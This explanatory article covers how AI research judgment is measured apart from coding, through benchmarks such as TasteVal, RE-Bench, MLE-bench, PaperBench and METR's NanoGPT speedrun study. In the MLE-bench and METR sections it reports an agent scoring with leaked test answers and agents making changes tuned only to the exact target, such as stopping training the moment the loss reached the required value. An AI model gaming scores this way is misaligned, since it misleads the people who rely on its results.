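# Measuring Research Judgment in AI Systems Separately from Coding Ability

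## What is research judgment, and why measure it apart from coding?

Research judgment is skill at choosing problems, forming ideas, designing experiments, predicting their outcomes and interpreting the results. Many researchers call it research taste. Its counterpart in artificial intelligence (AI) research is implementation, which means writing, debugging and running the code for an experiment that someone has already specified. Measuring the two separately began to matter when large language models, the systems behind chatbots, became good at implementation. Developers now run these models as agents, giving them tools such as a command line and leaving them to work through many steps on their own.

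OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human effort. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Usage figures cannot show whether the models would do that part badly or the staff simply prefer to keep it. To find out, researchers have built benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score) that test judgment itself.

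### One project from start to finish

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of this kind, includes a published example task. A researcher receives about 5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million of them to train a small language model. The training script is fixed apart from a few settings. The score is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, averaged equally over the nine languages. The researcher may use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor for the whole project.

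Problem choice means deciding which questions are worth the effort. Before anyone starts the example task, someone has already decided that choosing multilingual training data deserves those 40 hours, when the same processor could have been used for a new model design or a safety question.

Then the researcher needs an idea. The pool holds 1.21 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, and it mixes good articles with cookie notices, spam and machine-translated pages. One researcher might suspect that the junk is the main problem and propose a filter, while another might think it is the shortage of text in some languages and propose repeating the best documents in those languages. Idea quality is how promising and original such a proposal is before anyone has tested it.

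Experiment design turns the idea into a comparison that can show whether it is right. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the first experiment is deliberately simple. It gives every language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, takes documents in the order they come, filters nothing and leaves all settings at their defaults. There is so little Zulu text that the model has to go through it between four and five times. The run provides a reference point for seeing the effect of a later filter. For the same reason, the instructions call for the loss in each language as well as the average.

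Outcome prediction is the ability to accurately guess a run's result before starting it. This saves money because a researcher who correctly foresees that a filter will hardly change the loss can skip the run and spend the hours on something less certain.

Implementation then means writing code to read the compressed files, count tokens, cycle through the short languages, shuffle the documents, launch the training and log the loss every 50 steps. It also means finding the cause of any crashes. A programmer can do all of this well without having an opinion on whether the experiment was worth running.

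Researchers need judgment again when they interpret results, which means drawing the conclusion that the evidence supports and deciding what to do about it. Suppose the filter lowers the average loss from 3.52 to 3.50. The gain may be real, or a second run with the documents in a different order might have changed the loss just as much. The loss might also have improved on German and worsened on Zulu, which the average wouldn't show. Depending on how they interpret the result, the researcher refines the filter, tries the other idea or drops the problem. Experimental taste is the part of judgment used after the problem has been chosen, to design experiments and learn from their results.

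### Where researchers draw the line

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers how they spent their time. They described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which planning was vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging took most of the time. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, drew on that work to split AI research into "engineering" and "non-engineering" tasks. Within the non-engineering tasks, they distinguished strategic taste, which covers choosing a problem and noticing when an anomaly deserves a closer look, from tactical taste, which covers designing the experiment and analysing the results.

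Companies and institutes use similar schemes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing training) from research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work much more finely, into more than sixty tasks in six categories. Each task is rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI's staff assigned the ratings themselves and call them quite subjective.

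No scheme perfectly separates research judgment from coding ability. One of Owen's interviewees described asking an agent to try a method from a paper and, when it failed, not knowing whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. Some mistakes don't even cause a visible failure. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on measuring partial progress, several models tried to rebuild a published experiment in which two programs, one of them lying, argue over an image. Some versions looked mostly correct but lacked a minus sign on the liar's turns, which turned the contest into a cooperative game. A researcher with excellent judgment would still have misread the results, because they came from a different experiment.

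### Why coding may improve faster

Much of the recent progress in coding comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method works best with a verifiable reward, a score that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. People agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. A programming exercise with thorough tests comes close to meeting all five. Wei generalises this into the "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

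Research directions do poorly on the same list of criteria. Specialists disagree about which directions are good. Finding out may take years, as in Wei's example of a new diet, which is quick to propose but slow to test. Nobody can run ten thousand research programmes in parallel to score them. The results are also noisy, since a sound idea can fail because of a bug or too little computing power, and a poor one can look good for a while.

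Automatic checks also help after training, when the model is at work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from spring 2026, points out that an agent can write its own test suite and keep revising until the tests pass, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the project. The author judged that taste was improving substantially more slowly than general skill at agentic work. The author thinks this is because taste comes mainly from reinforcement learning in the relevant field or, failing that, from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The author estimates that pretraining progress is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. On one hard AI research task, the author's agents made as much progress as a strong professional would make in somewhere between a few days and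 a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were weak at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. This is one well-informed practitioner's impression of models from early 2026.

Some kinds of judgment are easier to check than others. The essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues against treating "hard to verify" as a single category, and one reader commented that tasks which are hard to verify only because checking takes a lot of resources will probably be automated much sooner than the rest. In the data-selection project, a forecast of the loss after filtering has a definite answer that takes some processor time to get, but whether multilingual data was the right thing to study may never have an answer that everyone accepts. If verifiability determines how fast AI systems improve, outcome prediction and experiment design should improve well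 before problem choice does.

### The argument that judgment will follow anyway

Judgment might also improve without anyone training it directly. Choosing an experiment draws on knowledge of the field, reasoning and keeping track of a long project, all of which tend to improve as models become more capable in general. Jaffe and Sherburn raise the possibility that the gains they measured in experimental taste were a by-product of general capability, and that no laboratory was yet trying to improve it.

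Research judgment may also appear to improve slowly partly because the measurements are crude. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* challenges the common claim that taste has feedback loops too long for any training trick to overcome. It tested 12 models released over about three years, giving each three attempts to reproduce the image-debate experiment and grading every attempt against 14 requirements. When attempts were graded only as reproduced or not, almost all failed until GPT-5, and the ability then seemed to appear all at once. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. A researcher who asks each new model for ideas and rejects them all could miss similar gradual improvement. The comparison is limited because rebuilding a published experiment is largely a coding task with a known answer. The result shows that pass-or-fail grading can hide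 progress, but it doesn't show whether judgment is improving.

Even under Redwood Research's pessimistic account, taste could improve quickly. If it comes mostly from pretraining, a year of unusually fast pretraining progress would improve it, and the author thought 2026 might be such a year.

### The case for measuring it separately

The simplest reason to measure research judgment and coding separately is that there is no other way to know whether they always rise together. If they did, a coding score could stand in for both. Yilin Huang argues for separate measurement in a 2026 position paper, *Why AI R&D Benchmarks Need to Measure Research Judgment Separately*. Jaffe and Sherburn cite that paper for their account of research taste, which they describe as deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them.

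The usual alternative is an end-to-end benchmark, which scores only the final result of a whole task. In the data-selection project, a disappointing final loss could come from a poor filtering idea or from a bug that threw away half the Korean text, and the number would look the same. A good score is just as ambiguous, because an agent that codes quickly and without breaks can try fifty mediocre ideas and keep the best.

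Existing benchmarks also cover research judgment less well than execution. Execution benchmarks are the densest cluster in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), and they share a strong mechanical signal, such as a score on held-out data or a rank in a competition. Novelty and interestingness have no such check, so tests of ideas rely on human ratings, language-model judges or measures of overlap with earlier papers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) therefore recommends more evaluations outside software engineering, including idea generation and curation. Epoch AI warns of "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

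One objection to measuring judgment separately is that engineering may be what matters. All eight of Owen's interviewees expected engineering to drive the automation of AI research over the following five years, and six thought that an AI able to solve the engineering tests then in development would automate a substantial fraction of their working hours. Mahajan and colleagues concede that automating engineering alone might speed up research to a worrying degree, and they give this as a reason why so few people have studied taste. But the objection weakens as agents take over more of the coding, because the tasks hardest to automate then fill more of a researcher's day and set the pace for everything else. OpenAI expects this in its own laboratories. The two doubters among Owen's interviewees made a similar point in 2024, saying that their work depended on more open-ended problems than the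 tests contained.

### What counts as the right answer

Every test of judgment needs a ground truth, the thing it treats as the right answer. Existing tests use three kinds.

The most direct way to measure research judgment is to compare it with expert opinion. Specialists compare two proposals, and the model scores a point when its choice matches theirs. This method suits questions that no experiment can settle, including which problem to work on. But specialists often disagree, and when a model's choice differs from the panel's, it may be wrong or it may reflect something the panel missed.

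Some measures of research judgment use what happened to a piece of work after publication instead of the opinions of an expert panel. Mahajan and colleagues use citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, so a paper gaining six a month outranks one gaining three. However, papers also gain citations because their authors are famous or have access to computing power, and a sample of published papers leaves out nearly all the ideas that failed.

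Realised outcomes come from running the experiment and observing the result, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste or reputation. This method covers only a narrow range of research, because the experiments have to be small, quick and cleanly scored. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to be easy to verify and to need only one processor, and they say both features may make their results overstate what models can do in frontier research.

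Tests of research judgment also differ in timing. A prospective test collects the model's judgment before the outcome exists, as in real research. A retrospective test, which uses finished work, is cheaper to run, but the model may have already read the results.

### How to read the scores

Pairwise accuracy is how often a judge picks the correct option from a pair. A model that chooses correctly in 60 of 100 pairs scores 60 percent, while random guessing would score about 50 percent.

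For forecasts stated as probabilities, researchers often use the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

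A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a score. With 60 right out of 100 independent pairs, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 50 to 70 percent, so the model may be doing little better than guessing. With 600 right out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 57 to 63 percent. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16 percent used statistical tests in their comparisons.

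An expert baseline is the score that human specialists reach on the same task under stated conditions. A model that scores 65 percent is close to the specialists if they score 68, but far behind if they score 95. The conditions need to be stated because an expert with ten minutes and no notes would score much lower than one with a week. TastyBench has no human baseline, which Mahajan and colleagues call a key obstacle to drawing any stronger conclusion.

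A test is contaminated when its answers, or close variants of them, were in the model's training data. On a test with two options per question, a model that has memorized 20 of 100 answers and guesses the rest will score about 60 percent without any research judgment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that tests built from GitHub, Kaggle competitions or published papers are at risk of contamination. Bean and colleagues found that 38 percent of the benchmarks in their review reused existing benchmarks or exams, which raises the same risk. Writing new tasks and keeping them secret reduces the risk, but outsiders then cannot inspect the questions.

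## How much judgment do RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench measure?

RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench are among the best-known end-to-end benchmarks for AI research work. In each, an agent writes and runs its own code for a problem that people have already chosen. They therefore don't test problem choice, unlike InnovationEval, in which models choose and run their own research. How much they test other parts of research judgment depends on what the agent receives at the start.

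### RE-Bench

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine learning tasks. Wijk and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, published it in 2024. In one task, the agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data) and must make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The score is based on the running time, on a scale where the original script gets 0 and a strong solution by the task's author gets 1. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) note in *PaperBench* that on most of the tasks the agent can run a scoring function to see its exact score while it works.

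RE-Bench fixes the metric but lets the agent choose the approach. To speed up a script, for example, an agent has to guess what is slowing it down, choose a change to try first and decide from the timings whether to keep it. RE-Bench therefore tests idea quality and experimental taste, although the scoring function removes much of the need to interpret results. It tests implementation just as much, because an agent gets no credit for a clever idea until the code runs.

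For the human comparison, Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. When both had two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. At 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

In 2026 RE-Bench matters mostly as part of METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists RE-Bench as one of the three sets of tasks used to calculate it. The other two cover general software engineering and small computer operations, so research judgment affects a time horizon even less than it affects a RE-Bench score.

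The human comparison has also become less useful. METR (2026) points out that most benchmarks of this kind have no human baseline, or have one only at 8 or 40 hours. An agent that can work for days soon exceeds the longest time for which there is a human score. METR also thinks it plausible that agents can solve "textbook" or "toy" problems well without being able to improve methods that experts have already heavily optimised.

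### MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. In one of the easier competitions, the agent receives 5.7 gigabytes of records of New York taxi rides and must predict the fares of other rides. It has up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor to submit a file of predictions. It can use a tool to check that the file is valid, but the tool doesn't reveal the score.

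A grading program then compares the predictions with the true fares and finds where the result would have ranked among the original human entrants. The agent earns a medal if that rank would have earned one on Kaggle. A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10 percent when at least 1,000 teams took part, and in the top 40 percent when fewer than 250 did. The main score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. The comparison with people is loose because human entrants often had weeks or months, while the agents had a day and could use methods that didn't exist when some of the competitions were held.

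Agents do well on MLE-bench by making good modelling choices. In the taxi competition, an agent might suspect that airport trips follow their own pricing rule and add the distance to the airport to the data. It also has to choose a type of model and hold back some rides to estimate its own accuracy. These are small-scale versions of forming ideas and designing experiments. The competition supplies everything else, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research often lacks even a clear problem statement, and that working out the dataset and the metric is part of the job. *FML-bench* (2025) adds the criticism that the emphasis on data pipelines and submission formatting may draw attention away from understanding of machine learning.

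The best MLE-bench result at launch was medals in 16.9 percent of attempts, by OpenAI's o1-preview running inside AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. A scaffold is the program around a model that prompts it, runs its code and keeps track of its work. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.7 percent of attempts with AIDE, but in only 4.4 and 0.8 percent with two general-purpose scaffolds. Those two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out. Part of the score therefore comes from a search strategy that people wrote, rather than from the model.

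By February 2026 the top entry on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* leaderboard had a score of 77.8 percent, but its developers had disclosed that their agent used leaked test answers. In a competition about requests for free pizza, for instance, one column of the data reveals which requests succeeded. The best result without a leakage flag was 61.3 percent. OpenAI plans to fix the leaks in a second version. It also lists three competitions in which the top human score is barely better than the median, so a tiny gain in accuracy can decide whether an agent gets a medal.

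MLE-bench can still reveal differences between agents. The two agents tied for the best unflagged score earned medals in about 80 percent of attempts at the easiest competitions and about 40 percent at the hardest. In April 2026, OpenAI still used 30 of the competitions to test GPT-5.5, which outperformed its predecessor.

The rise in MLE-bench scores since 2024 is hard to attribute to better judgment in the models. Famou-Agent's score rose from 43.6 to 59.6 percent between October and December 2025, while its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed the same. Scores also depend on running time. PiEvolve scored 61.3 percent in 24 hours but only 52.0 percent in 12.

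### PaperBench

PaperBench gives the agent the idea as well as the problem. Starace and colleagues selected 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. One of them, *What Will My Model Forget?*, is about forecasting which examples a language model will start to get wrong after an update. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and has to reproduce the results without looking at the original code. It must write all the code itself, including a script that runs the experiments from start to finish. The graders run that script on a fresh machine, so an agent gains nothing by typing in the published numbers.

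The score comes from a rubric, a checklist in the form of a tree. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, and the 20 rubrics together contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items. Some items concern the code, such as whether it generates a particular model's predictions on a particular dataset. Others concern whether an experiment ran, or whether its results match the paper's, such as whether the forecasts get worse without a certain term in the formula. The final score is the share of items that the submission satisfies, weighted by importance.

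A language model grades the submissions, because an expert needs tens of hours to grade each one. The model's grades agree fairly well with those of human graders, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that equals 1 when there are no errors) of 0.83.

PaperBench requires little research judgment because the paper being replicated supplies the hypothesis, the main experiments and the results to aim for. The agent still has to fill gaps in the description, decide which parts to do first and work out why a number comes out wrong. That last step is a kind of interpretation, but it is easier when the paper gives the right answer.

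When PaperBench launched, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0 percent, and o1 scored 13.2 percent. When Starace and colleagues prevented the agents from stopping early and told them to work piece by piece, o1 rose to 24.4 percent and Claude fell to 16.1 percent. Changing the instructions was therefore enough to reverse their ranking.

PaperBench also recruited eight people who held or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, they scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 percent for o1. But the human figure is the best of three attempts at each paper, while the o1 figure is an average over repeated runs. The participants could also use AI assistants.

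These results are too old to show how current models perform, and published scores for newer ones are scarce. OpenAI's April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-5.5 listed four tests of AI self-improvement, none of them PaperBench or RE-Bench. Any new PaperBench score could be inflated, because code for almost all the papers is online and newer models may have seen it in training.

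Two of the tests on OpenAI's list come closer to measuring interpretation. In the first, models look for the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. Experienced researchers took hours to days to fix these bugs. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5 percent. In the second, models use old code, logs and experiment data to explain 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. The best of the three models compared scored 5.8 percent. Both tests require reading a lot of code, so a model might score low because its judgment is weak or just because it struggled to find the relevant file.

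### Why one final score cannot separate the two skills

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An agent that has probability $p = 0.05$ of succeeding on each attempt and makes 40 attempts will succeed at least once about 87 percent of the time. So will an agent with $p = 0.4$ and 4 attempts. The first agent might have poor ideas but write code very quickly, while the second might choose good ideas but work slowly. The final score wouldn't show this difference. Even knowing $p$ wouldn't be enough to measure judgment, because bad ideas and bugs both lower $p$.

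Chan and colleagues found a similar pair of agents. GPT-4o earned a medal in 17.0 percent of competitions with six attempts at each, while o1-preview earned one in 16.9 percent with a single attempt at each.

Agents also make many attempts within a single run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running for about two days to improve the training of a small language model. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which Karpathy had not found by hand. Together they cut the model's training time by about 11 percent.

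Trying many things works best when successes are easy to recognise. RE-Bench's scoring function lets an agent keep the fastest script. On MLE-bench the agent has to estimate which of its solutions is best, and AIDE sometimes chose wrongly and missed a medal that another of its solutions would have earned.

The formula overestimates the benefit of repetition because an agent doesn't have the same chance on every task. If o1-preview had a 16.9 percent chance of a medal in each competition, it would win a medal in about 77 percent of them within eight attempts. The actual figure was 34.1 percent, because the model won medals repeatedly in some competitions and rarely or never in others.

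RE-Bench's comparison of agents and human experts at different time budgets fits this pattern. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could generate and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. In two hours, an agent can make many attempts, while a person may still be reading the code. The agents' early lead could come entirely from a large $k$. With more time, the experts kept improving, while further attempts helped the agents less.

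The experts may have won on RE-Bench in the end because they had better research judgment and so better ideas, or just because they were better at managing a long project. PaperBench showed a similar pattern. o1 led in the early hours, but it improved little after the first hour and fell behind the human participants after 24 hours. Everyone on PaperBench worked from the same idea, so better ideas can't explain much of the human advantage there. Starace and colleagues attribute the plateau to o1's failure to work out how to improve its submission over a longer period. To separate the two explanations on RE-Bench, a test would have to hold one skill constant, for instance by giving every model's experiment designs to the same coder.

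### Shallow and deep optimisation

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, offer a simple mathematical account of why agents start fast and then stall. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, given enough time. An agent picks faster but can only reach the lower ones. If $\lambda$ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree is

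$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on human and agent work, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose an agent can reach 60 percent of the improvements and finds them five times as fast as a person ($\lambda = 0.6$, $r_A = 5$, $r_H = 1$). After spending half a unit of money, the agent has found 55 percent of all the improvements and the person 39 percent. After one unit, the person is just ahead, with 63 percent against 60. After two units, the person has 86 percent and the agent still has 60. Running the agent a second time adds almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty say that two agents are not as good as two people, even though one agent can be as good as one person.

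If the model is right, a score on an optimisation task depends heavily on the starting point, because an agent will make more progress on an algorithm that only people have worked on than on one that other agents have already improved. Cunningham and Shetty give two different estimates of how far agents could reach in March 2026, about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

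In this model, a low apple is any improvement an agent can reach, so the model doesn't show what the agents lack. An improvement might be out of reach because it takes an original idea or a month of careful engineering. To find out how much an agent's reach depends on its judgment, someone has to grade the ideas themselves.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. A METR researcher, with help from the AI coding agent Claude Code, rated each record by how non-obvious the idea was (METR, 2026). Shallow changes include upgrading a software library or adjusting a setting. Moderate changes adapt a known method in a way that takes expertise. Deep changes are new ideas or surprising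 borrowings from another field, such as a new attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates words to one another). A breakthrough is new research that others widely adopt. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, began in the speedrun and was later used to train much larger models.

A change's depth is only loosely related to its score. Muon cut the training time by 21 percent, while switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool, gave a 30 percent speedup. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper changes added a factor of only about 1.5, for a total of 31. A benchmark that scored each change by its percentage speedup would rank FlexAttention above Muon, although Muon was the one that reflected original research judgment and proved useful elsewhere. However, noticing early that a new tool is worth adopting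 is also a kind of judgment, even when the change itself is simple.

In the records, AI agents share credit with human partners for four of the improvements, all of them shallow or moderate. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, an error that people had missed for months. METR doesn't treat the four records as strong evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people, because a random sample of recent human records looks much the same. It is also unclear how much the human partners directed the work or how many failed attempts came first.

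### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR used the crossing point between people and agents as a measure. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. An agent with a horizon of $3,000 achieves more than a person on smaller budgets, but it has run out of cheap improvements by about $3,000, so the person achieves more on larger budgets. Unlike a score at a single time limit, the measure reflects how quickly progress slows.

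METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun. To estimate the human effort, the researchers interviewed two frequent contributors and had a language model estimate the hours spent on each record. They estimated roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 percent improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

The interviews also showed that contributors spent most of their hours on ideas that failed, and that once an idea worked, carrying it out was usually quick. For one record, a contributor explored for about 20 hours before finding the right hypothesis and then needed very little time for coding. Another tried about 30 ideas over three days, of which one, the new attention mechanism, made training 3.1 percent faster. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one contributor said. Progress at this level of optimisation therefore depends heavily on research judgment, and a person's success rate per idea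 can be as low as that of Karpathy's agent.

METR started six models from the 78th record, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 graphics processors and spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Both agents had kept changes that looked faster by chance, so their horizon was $0. This is a failure of interpretation, and a benchmark that accepted each agent's own best score would not have detected it. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1 percent. METR considers speedups of this size equal to one or two human contributions.

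METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the two models' changes. The maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the ideas, which accounted for about 60 percent of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50 percent of that from GPT-5.5. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's reworking of how the program loads its data, which the model found by studying how long each training step took. Some of the rejected changes worked only for this exact target, such as stopping the training the first time the loss reached the required value. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. This review is better evidence of the agents' research judgment than the dollar figures are, because it separates good general ideas from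 tricks that happen to save half a second.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. If a 1 percent improvement cost $1,000 of human work instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. If it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The human figure also covers only labour, whereas experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, but doubts that a cheaper one would change the horizons dramatically or let the agents find more.

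Contamination is a further problem for any test based on a public competition. METR discarded an earlier set of runs that began from the 12th record because the models had already learned about later ones. One agent wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then used an idea from the 14th record. When METR asked the models about records after the 78th, none could identify any. The drawback of starting from such a recent record is that agents had already contributed to it. On the apple-picking account, that leaves fewer easy improvements and shortens the horizons.

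## What do scores show when every model uses the same coder?

TasteVal separates judgment from coding by having each model design experiments and one coding agent carry them all out. Because the models share a coding agent, differences in their scores should come mainly from the experiments they asked for and what they learned from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn, who had both worked on MLE-bench, released TasteVal in October 2026. TasteVal gives every model a fixed problem, so it measures experimental taste but not problem choice.

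Jaffe and Sherburn wrote TasteVal's eight tasks and keep them secret to avoid contamination. The public can read only the multilingual data-selection task described earlier, which is not one of the eight. Each of the eight had to pass three checks before any expert tried it: a review of the written specification, trial runs by agents, and an attempt by a person to cheat the scoring before solving the task honestly.

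### From proposal to result

The model under test plays the Researcher. It can read the instructions and the training data, search the web and keep notes, but it cannot write or run experiment code. The Coder does that, and is always Claude Opus 4.8 working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The Researcher has 40 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and 120 hours of elapsed time. Only time when the processor is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so reading and thinking use none of it.

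In the data-selection task, the texts used for scoring are clean, unlike the pool. The Researcher may delete words and lines, repeat documents or rank them with an existing language model, but it may not translate or generate text. Its first proposal is the simple experiment with equal shares for all nine languages.

Before the Coder sees a proposal, an experiment monitor, which is another copy of Opus 4.8, checks it. The monitor would reject "clean up the German text and train on it", because the Coder would have to decide what counts as clean. It would also reject a proposal that included the filtering code, because programming is the Coder's job. The equal-shares proposal passes because it states how much text each language gets, in which order, and what to do when the Zulu text runs out, but leaves the programming to the Coder.

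The Coder then builds the dataset, trains the model and scores it on a validation set and a test set. The Researcher sees the validation score but not the test score, which decides the final result. The Coder may report the loss in each language, but it must not suggest that Zulu did badly because of the repetition, or that a filter would help. A report monitor sends back any report that contains a test score, an interpretation or advice. The Researcher has to draw its own conclusions and propose the next experiment, and the cycle continues until the 40 hours run out.

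Another agent, the Liaison, answers questions about the Coder's progress, such as whether a run is slow or stuck. It doesn't provide code or research advice.

Even with a fixed Coder, the scores might favor Claude models. The Coder and both monitors are Claude models, and other Claude models might write proposals that suit them. Any such advantage is too small to decide every comparison, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Opus 5.0.

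### The human experts

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt at each task as the expert baseline, which is a higher bar than average expert performance. The experts had the same budgets as the models and directed the same Coder, which was not told whether a person or a model had written a proposal. An average expert attempt cost $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour, while an average run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282.

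The set-up may have suited the models better than the experts. The experiment monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of 49 proposals per human attempt, but only 0.5 of 24 per Opus 5.5 run. Three quarters of the human rejections were for missing details. But rejections use no processor time, and the experts' rejection rate was 69 percent lower in the last ten processor hours than in the first ten, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not see the rejections as clear evidence that the set-up held the experts back. The experts asked the Liaison a median of 28 questions per attempt, compared with four in the model runs that used it.

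### How the compute multiplier works

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much processor time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. Suppose the best expert on the data-selection task finishes the 40 hours with a loss of 3.40, and a model reaches that loss after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, meaning the model used its processor time twice as efficiently.

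A weaker model may never reach 3.40. If it finishes its 40 hours at 3.50, and the expert had reached 3.50 after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. In both cases the comparison uses the final score of the weaker run, because that is the best score both runs reached. If $s^*$ is that score, the multiplier is

$$m = \frac{T_E(s^*)}{T_M(s^*)}$$

where $T_E$ and $T_M$ are the processor hours that the expert and the model needed to reach it.

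This formula works poorly for models much weaker or much stronger than the experts. If a model's final score is below the expert's first result, the formula uses the time of that first result, no matter how low the score is. If a model overtakes the expert after 20 hours, its multiplier is 2 whether it finishes slightly or far ahead.

Jaffe and Sherburn deal with this by using GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0 as reference points. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in time, then convert the result using models that can be compared with two references. Suppose one such model has a multiplier of 1.2 against the experts and 0.8 against Opus 5.0. Opus 5.0 would then be about 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times as efficient as the experts. A newer model with a multiplier of 1.4 against Opus 5.0 would have a multiplier of 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 against the experts.

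The conversion rate between two references varies by up to a factor of nine across tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn calculate it separately for each task and average it over several linking models. The newest models' scores therefore depend on both the human attempts and these conversions.

The performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of speed, on a scale where a naive baseline is 0 and the best expert is 1. If the naive loss is 3.60 and the expert's is 3.40, a model that finishes at 3.38 has reduced the loss by 0.22, compared with the expert's 0.20, so its performance multiplier is 1.1.

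### Results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models in their main comparison, with about six runs per task for each. These are some of the results, with each model at a high or maximum reasoning setting where it has one:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 |
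| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22.4 |
| Human experts (best per task) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 |
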